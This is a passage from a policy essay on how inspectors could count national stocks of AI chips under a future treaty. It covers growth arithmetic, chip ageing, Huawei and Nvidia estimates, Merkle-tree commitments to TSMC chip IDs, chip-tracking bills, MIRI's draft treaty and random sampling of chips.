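But the evidence from China gives little support to this optimism. Public estimates of Huawei's output differ by half or more, and the figure an American official gave Congress was a quarter of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated. The testimony may not have reflected the government's best secret estimate, and the official may have meant only new production in Chinese factories. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that the government knew Huawei's output to within 5 per cent. Export controls have also given Chinese buyers a strong reason to conceal purchases, years before any treaty.

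The American stock should be easier to count. Nvidia publishes audited accounts, and five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If those companies let inspectors compare their purchase records with Nvidia's sales and with the chips in their data centres, an error below 5 per cent seems achievable. The Chinese government might still distrust American manufacturers' records, and the American government would have the same doubts about Huawei's. Neither side would have much time to resolve these doubts in a crisis.

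An error of 5 per cent is a reasonable target when counting the chips of a country that cooperates fully, but outsiders cannot currently get close to that for a country that does not. A treaty that required deeper cuts would depend more on that cooperation.

### How growth changes the error

The American and Russian fissile stocks date mostly from the Cold War, so the errors in counting them are old and no longer growing. Most AI chips are new. If yearly output doubles every year, a country that makes 1 million chips in one year makes 2 million in the next and 4 million in the year after that. Each year's output is slightly more than all earlier output combined, so about half of all the chips ever made are less than a year old.

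Actual growth has been faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant. At 2.5-fold growth, about 60 per cent of all computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and 84 per cent is less than two years old. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about as much as the world had at the end of 2025.

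When the stock of chips grows fast, the chips that inspectors missed early on become a smaller share of it. Suppose a country has made 1 million chips, and inspectors have missed 100,000 of them. The total doubles every year, and inspectors miss 5 per cent of the new chips.

| Years after the first count | Chips ever made | Missed in the first count | Missed since then | All missed chips | Share of the total |
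|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 4,000,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | 100,000 | 350,000 | 450,000 | 5.6% |

After three years, the original 100,000 missing chips are only 1.25 per cent of all chips, but the total number missing has risen to 450,000 because inspectors have also missed many of the new ones.

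Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the purpose of the cap. If the treaty then obliged the country to destroy 90 per cent of its counted chips, it would keep about 1.2 million instead of the intended 800,000, an excess of 405,000 chips, or 51 per cent. The same treaty three years earlier would have left it with 190,000 chips instead of 100,000, an excess of 90,000, or 90 per cent. Waiting would have almost halved the excess as a percentage but more than quadrupled the number of excess chips. The percentage matters most to a government worried about the balance with its rival. The absolute number matters more if the cap is meant to prevent any secret project that needs thousands of chips, and 405,000 would be enough for many such projects.

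A hidden stock of chips may also become more useful over time, even if it doesn't grow. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms among the main difficulties for verification, because they let developers do more with the same chips. A hundred thousand hidden chips could therefore support a more capable AI system in three years than today, even as their share of the world's computing power fell.

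An old counting error shrinks as a share of the chip stock only while the stock grows. A treaty that stopped production would stop that share from shrinking, and any later cuts to the stock would increase it. A country therefore could not accumulate a large error in the years before such a treaty and rely on growth to make it unimportant afterwards.

The case for declaring early is therefore different for chips. Old nuclear records matter because they describe most of the material that exists, but a delivery note for AI chips from 2022 describes very little of the present stock, so losing it would do little harm. A government that waits loses the chance to record new chips as they leave the factory. If inspectors in the example had missed none of the new chips, the gap after three years would still be 100,000. A 90 per cent cut would then have left the country 11 per cent above the intended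 amount, instead of 51 per cent.

Rapid growth also makes chips harder to count. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia usually records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips may not be working in a data centre until weeks or months later. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about 7 per cent of all chips will have left the seller within the past month, and about 14 per cent within the past two. An inspection of only working data centres could miss all of those, even in an honest country. Inspectors would have to check warehouses, assembly plants and shipments at almost the same time, as the IAEA did with South Africa's facilities.

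### Ageing chips

Unlike plutonium, AI chips fail or become uneconomic after several years, though experts disagree about how many. The Institute for Progress finds that companies have used recent generations of chips to train leading AI models for about four years each. It also reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips still relied mainly on the generation that Nvidia had introduced in 2022.

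Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that growth makes them unimportant. Arithmetic mostly supports this. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up about 2.6 per cent of all chips ever made. If output doubles each year, they make up about 6 per cent. Inspectors who had no idea how many of these older chips still worked would then be uncertain about 6 per cent of the total, which is more than the 5 per cent that the optimist hopes for.

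Under a cap that ended growth, retirements would soon matter much more. If a country made the same number of chips every year for eight years, and each lasted four years, half of those chips would be out of use. The country could then hide many chips by claiming they had worn out. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips, or at least count them before they left the data centre.

Ageing would also reduce the number of hidden chips that work. If a state hid 50,000 chips when a cap began, fewer would work each year, and the state would have to obtain replacements or spare parts secretly. Hidden plutonium needs no such supply. A gap in a chip baseline is therefore more likely to shrink with time, provided that inspectors can prevent secret production and smuggling. But a state that wants the chips for one large AI project may need them for only a few years.

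### Counting chips or computing power

Negotiators would have to decide whether to limit the number of chips or their total computing power. Inspectors can count chips directly, but chips vary widely in computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Those chips amount to 880,000 and 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e) respectively, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power. If inspectors missed 50,000 chips, they would miss about 29,000 H100e if the chips were average Huawei ones and about 195,000 if they were average Nvidia ones.

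A limit on the number of chips would also let a country increase its computing power by replacing old chips with better ones. According to Epoch AI, the number of Google's chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 20 per cent more powerful.

A limit on computing power would close that loophole, but inspectors would then have to know the model of every chip, including those they had not seen. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled, 30 per cent more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 216,000. In computing power, Epoch AI's estimate is 54 per cent higher, at 480,000 H100e compared with 312,000. The gap is wider because Epoch AI thinks a larger share of the chips were newer, more powerful models.

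The unit of measurement can cause more disagreement than the count. Some newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026 would be 21-fold using 8-bit performance for Nvidia's newer chips, or 49-fold using 4-bit performance. Negotiators who left the unit vague could disagree about total computing power by a factor of more than two, even if they agreed on how many chips of each model there were.

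No single measure of speed captures everything a chip can do. When an AI system is answering questions or carrying out tasks, rather than learning, it depends heavily on how fast its chips can move data to and from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap measured in H100e would have missed much of that increase.

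A treaty could reduce these problems by having the parties declare chips by model and number, then convert them to computing power with a fixed table that they update when new models appear. Inspectors could then check the physical count without settling how much computing power each chip counts for. If the parties later changed the conversion, they could recalculate the baseline without recounting the chips.

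## Securing chip records before an agreement exists

Inspectors who receive a declaration of chips by model and number will need independent figures to compare it with. Factories, packaging plants, sellers and customs offices already routinely create suitable records. Governments and companies could secure those records now, before a treaty exists, and then take steps that are more expensive, reveal more confidential information or use up more political goodwill.

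| Step | Who could take it | What inspectors would gain | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep factory, packaging, sales and customs records | Companies and governments | Figures for production, imports and exports | Whether anyone has altered the records |
| Publish cryptographic commitments to them | Any company with such records | Proof that the records have not changed since | Whether they were accurate, and where the chips went |
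| Register chips and owners | A national government | A last known owner and place for each chip | Chips that never entered the register |
| Exchange declarations | Two or more governments | A figure that each government has to defend | Whether the figure is complete |
| Inspect | Governments willing to admit inspectors | Direct evidence of which chips are present | What is at undeclared sites |

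### Several records of the same chip

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A factory makes many dies on a disc of silicon called a wafer and tests them. A packaging plant combines the good dies with memory to make finished chips. The designer, such as Nvidia, invoices a buyer, and customs offices log any shipment that crosses a border.

These records are more useful together than separately. Suppose a factory reports 1 million good dies, and a packaging plant reports 450,000 finished chips with two dies each. The chips account for 900,000 dies, leaving a gap of 100,000 that nobody would notice without the packaging records. The missing dies may be in a warehouse, the plant may have ruined them, or someone may have diverted them.

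*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data among ten ways to check compliance. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, it would probably have undeclared data centres. But a state could evade this check by making its own chips or relying on older ones, so customs records cannot replace factory records.

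A government could order companies to keep all these records for, say, twenty years. This would cost little more than storage, and officials would not have to see the contents.

### Do chip records decay?

British companies lawfully destroyed some of their early nuclear records after 30 years. Chip records are less likely to disappear, because they are mostly digital and recent. The US Export Administration Regulations generally require exporters to keep records for five years. American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so exporters could start discarding records of the earliest controlled shipments in late 2027, though those shipments are a very small part of today's stock of chips.

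Company practice is harder to establish. Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC must still have a list of the chips it has made in the last few years, because manufacturers use chip identifiers to trace production faults. This inference is plausible, but Cankaya cites no document that confirms it. TSMC could settle the matter by publishing its rules for keeping production data.

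Records of who has each chip are more fragile. A factory knows its own customer, but a chip may then pass to a server assembler, a cloud company and a second-hand dealer. Cankaya reports that in December 2025 American authorities shut down a network that had used shell companies and false shipping documents to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. Shell companies are unlikely to leave records behind when they close.

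Even a small risk of losing records at each sale adds up. Suppose each chip changes hands three times, and each time there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody can later produce a genuine record. The trail will then be broken for about 14 per cent of chips. The 5 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a trail can become unreliable even if most sellers keep good records.

Scrapping chips causes a similar problem. If a company shreds 1,000 old chips without recording their serial numbers, inspectors cannot later tell whether those chips were destroyed or hidden.

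Even intact records can lose their value if the other side stops trusting them. That could happen within weeks of a government realising that a production figure will decide how many chips it may keep. Cankaya expects rivals to then dispute any claim about past production, for fear that someone has already infiltrated or pressured TSMC.

There is some evidence that chipmakers have disloyal insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. But photographing a screen is much easier than altering a production database and all its backups unnoticed, and Cankaya gives no example of anyone altering chip records. The risk of tampering is still worth taking seriously, because a rival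 could reject an inconvenient figure on suspicion alone.

### Cankaya's proposal for TSMC

TSMC could protect its list against later suspicion by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it now. The list would consist of identifiers already in the silicon. Under an industry standard called the Electronic Chip ID, a factory permanently writes a code into each die while it is still on the wafer. The code normally gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the code through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Cankaya assumes that TSMC uses this standard or its own equivalent.

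The factory writes the code by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. Someone could damage a code, but replacing it with a chosen one would take specialised laboratory work on every die, so a smuggler with thousands of chips would find it far easier to forge an invoice.

Cankaya proposes that TSMC combine all the codes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose TSMC has made only four chips. It first hashes each chip's ID. It then joins the hashes of chips 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for chips 3 and 4, and hashes those two results together. The final hash is the root of the tree. The hashes in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

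| What TSMC hashes | Original hash | Hash after someone changes chip 3's ID |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1's ID | A91C | A91C |
| Chip 2's ID | 07E4 | 07E4 |
| Chip 3's ID | 5D3B | 2A06 |
| Chip 4's ID | C268 | C268 |
| Hashes of chips 1 and 2 | 1F70 | 1F70 |
| Hashes of chips 3 and 4 | 8B95 | 61CF |
| Hashes of both pairs (the root) | E4D2 | 90A7 |

TSMC publishes only the root, E4D2. If an employee later changes chip 3's ID in the database, anyone who recalculates the tree will get 90A7 instead of E4D2. Deleting the chip would also change the root. A mismatch shows that the list has changed but not which entry is wrong, so TSMC would still need a clean copy to correct the list.

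TSMC can also prove that one chip was on the list without revealing the others. Suppose inspectors find chip 3 in a data centre and read its ID. TSMC gives them the hash of chip 4, C268, and the hash of the first pair, 1F70. The inspectors hash chip 3's ID and get 5D3B. They combine that with C268 to get 8B95, then combine 8B95 with 1F70 to get E4D2, which matches the published root. For a list of a million chips, TSMC would need to supply only 20 hashes, because the number of hashes halves at each level of the tree.

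In practice TSMC would need to disguise the entries further, because chip IDs follow a pattern and inspectors who had received the hash of chip 4 could hash likely IDs until one matched. TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number to each ID before hashing it, as in a sealed nuclear declaration. The number of hashes in a proof also reveals the approximate length of the list. TSMC could hide the length by padding the tree with dummy entries, but it would have to identify the dummies when inspectors eventually counted the chips.

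Each time TSMC added a batch of IDs, it would publish a new root without disclosing the size of the batch. The technology is well tested. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing, which is true of the calculation, but staff would also have to gather and check the records.

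### What the root cannot show

The root proves that a particular list existed on a particular date, but the list may have been incomplete. If TSMC had left out 50,000 chips before publishing, every later check would still succeed. Cankaya considers this far-fetched, because somebody would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and keep potential whistleblowers quiet. This argument is fairly convincing for existing chips but will be weaker for chips that TSMC makes after governments start discussing a cap, which is another reason to commit to the older lists early.

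The list also doesn't show where a chip went. An ID may belong to a chip in Texas, a smuggled chip in Shenzhen or a die that failed during packaging. Because the factory writes IDs before packaging, its list covers dies rather than finished chips. Packaging plants would have to commit to their own lists linking each finished chip to the dies inside it.

The proposal also covers only one manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC's list should include the dies that Huawei stockpiled from it, which could help settle one of the largest uncertainties about China's stock. But the list would not cover dies made in Chinese factories.

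### Registers and location checks

A register would add an owner and a location to each ID. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short memo with proposals for the US Department of Commerce, recommends registering chips at manufacture and reporting later transfers. Such a register could show the last known holder of a missing chip.

In December 2026, Congress was considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad. It was one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses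 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills needed only his approval to join the package, but they had not yet become law.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would be enough, as would signals that verify a chip's location. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

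A larger gap for a baseline is that the bill leaves out chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. It covers chips abroad because it is meant to catch smuggling. The Commerce Department could therefore have good records of American chips in Malaysia but no comparable record of those in Virginia.

Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would give Chinese buyers one more reason to conceal their chips. The package could therefore improve chip records in some countries while making China's stock harder to count.

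Whether companies can track chips reliably is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the account from MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

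Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers prove the identity and location of each chip. The Commerce Department uses the records in its audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The scheme is close to a working register, but it covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

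Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing, but not always from one across the strait in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart explain that servers in known places can check a chip's location by timing its replies. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, so it is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

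Existing American rules mostly concern who may obtain chips. The January 2025 framework for controlling their worldwide spread is no longer in force, and a separate rule requires extra checks in the manufacture of advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026). These rules can produce useful records, but they are designed to stop prohibited transactions rather than count a national stock of chips.

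### A draft treaty with a chip register

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Its draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has detailed rules for declaring chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to:

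- find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s;
- bring these clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit;
- submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, with serial numbers where available.

Parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by falsely claiming they had been scrapped.

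A separate article covers production. Monitoring would run from the manufacture of the dies and high-bandwidth memory through packaging, sale and installation. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. These rules are necessary because a register soon goes out of date. If the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all chips would be newer than a 90-day-old register.

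Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Old sales records would therefore be most useful for smaller sites, which use too little power to stand out. The draft's commentary considers setting earlier deadlines for the largest sites, but warns that this could give states more opportunity to hide chips elsewhere.

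The 120-day deadline would be much easier to meet if governments had prepared. The steps MIRI suggests taking now include tracking chips, mapping smuggling routes, sharing the locations of large data centres and not building secret ones. It also sketches a hypothetical path in which the United States and China begin with limited declarations about chips and later exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres.

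As of early December 2026, neither government had announced such an exchange, and their talks on AI and that autumn's calls to slow AI development had produced no public plan to declare computing power.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests why formal declarations may take time. States under safeguards give the IAEA itemised lists of the nuclear material at each facility. Krawec proposes similar confidential reports on the hardware in data centres, but rates their feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand them. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium. A company could partly work around the lack of an international authority by compiling the hardware report now and publishing only its hash. Inspectors could open the report if a treaty body were ever created.

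### Testing completeness by sampling

If a factory's list of IDs survived, inspectors could choose IDs at random and ask the parties to produce those chips, a test that is impossible for plutonium. If 5 per cent of the chips on the list were hidden, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one hidden chip. To estimate the hidden share to within 1 percentage point, inspectors would need to sample about 1,900 chips.

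Inspectors would need a sample of about the same size whether the list had 1 million chips or 100 million. The percentage error would therefore depend on how many chips they sampled, not on old measurement errors that they could no longer correct. Nuclear inspectors cannot sample plutonium this way because it has no serial numbers and no one has a list of every gram that a reactor made.

The test works only if the original list is complete, the parties admit inspectors wherever the sampled chips are, and owners can prove which chips they scrapped. If 5 per cent of the listed chips were hidden and another 10 per cent had gone to recyclers without any record, inspectors would find 15 per cent missing and could not tell which of those were hidden. Photographing and logging chips before destroying them is cheap, and those records could be as valuable to later inspectors as the factory's list.

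### Secrecy, distrust and delay

Chipmakers have commercial reasons to hide how much they produce and for whom. This is a serious objection to a public register, but a weak one to preserving records or publishing a root, since neither reveals production. Secrecy is harder to maintain once inspections begin. Wasil and colleagues propose visiting chip factories to establish their output, and acknowledge that governments may find on-site inspections intrusive. Confidential reporting to an international body would reduce the commercial damage if companies trusted that body to prevent leaks.

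Military secrecy is harder to accommodate. A list of data centres and their capacities would help a rival estimate how much computing power a country's armed forces could use and decide where to attack it. This worry is reasonable, because the commentary in MIRI's draft lists as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable. A government could start by declaring a national total, or seal the entries for individual sites and open them only when a dispute arose. For chips in secret military facilities, it could borrow from deferred verification and declare a closed total. But chips don't have to leave a facility to be useful, so inspectors might wait indefinitely to check that total.

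Records from one side's companies may also fail to convince the other. China has good reason to be wary of Nvidia's location data, which helps American officials enforce export controls against Chinese buyers. Beijing denounced the American chip bills in July 2026 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Cankaya proposes relying on TSMC, which neither Washington nor Beijing controls. This only partly solves the problem, because TSMC depends on American customers and is in Taiwan, which China claims.

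To work around Taiwan's status, MIRI suggests an arrangement for chips similar to the one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the Agency and the United States. Commitments from several companies would be harder to dismiss than TSMC's alone, because anyone inventing or concealing a large batch of chips would have to make the records of the die factory, the memory supplier and the packaging plant match. Huawei and its suppliers could also publish roots for their own records without telling the United States how many chips they make.

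The remaining objection is that no special measures are needed now, because ordinary business records will probably survive until an agreement is close. This may well be right for most sales and production data. Companies need the data themselves, and the oldest records matter less and less as the stock of chips grows rapidly. If negotiations began in 2028, inspectors could probably still obtain most of the paperwork for the chips in use.

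But ordinary business practice does not guarantee a record of every resale or scrapped chip, and it does not rule out that someone has edited the database. A company also cannot make up for a late start. If TSMC published its first root in 2029, it could prove that nobody had altered the list since then, but not that the 2026 entries had stayed the same until then.
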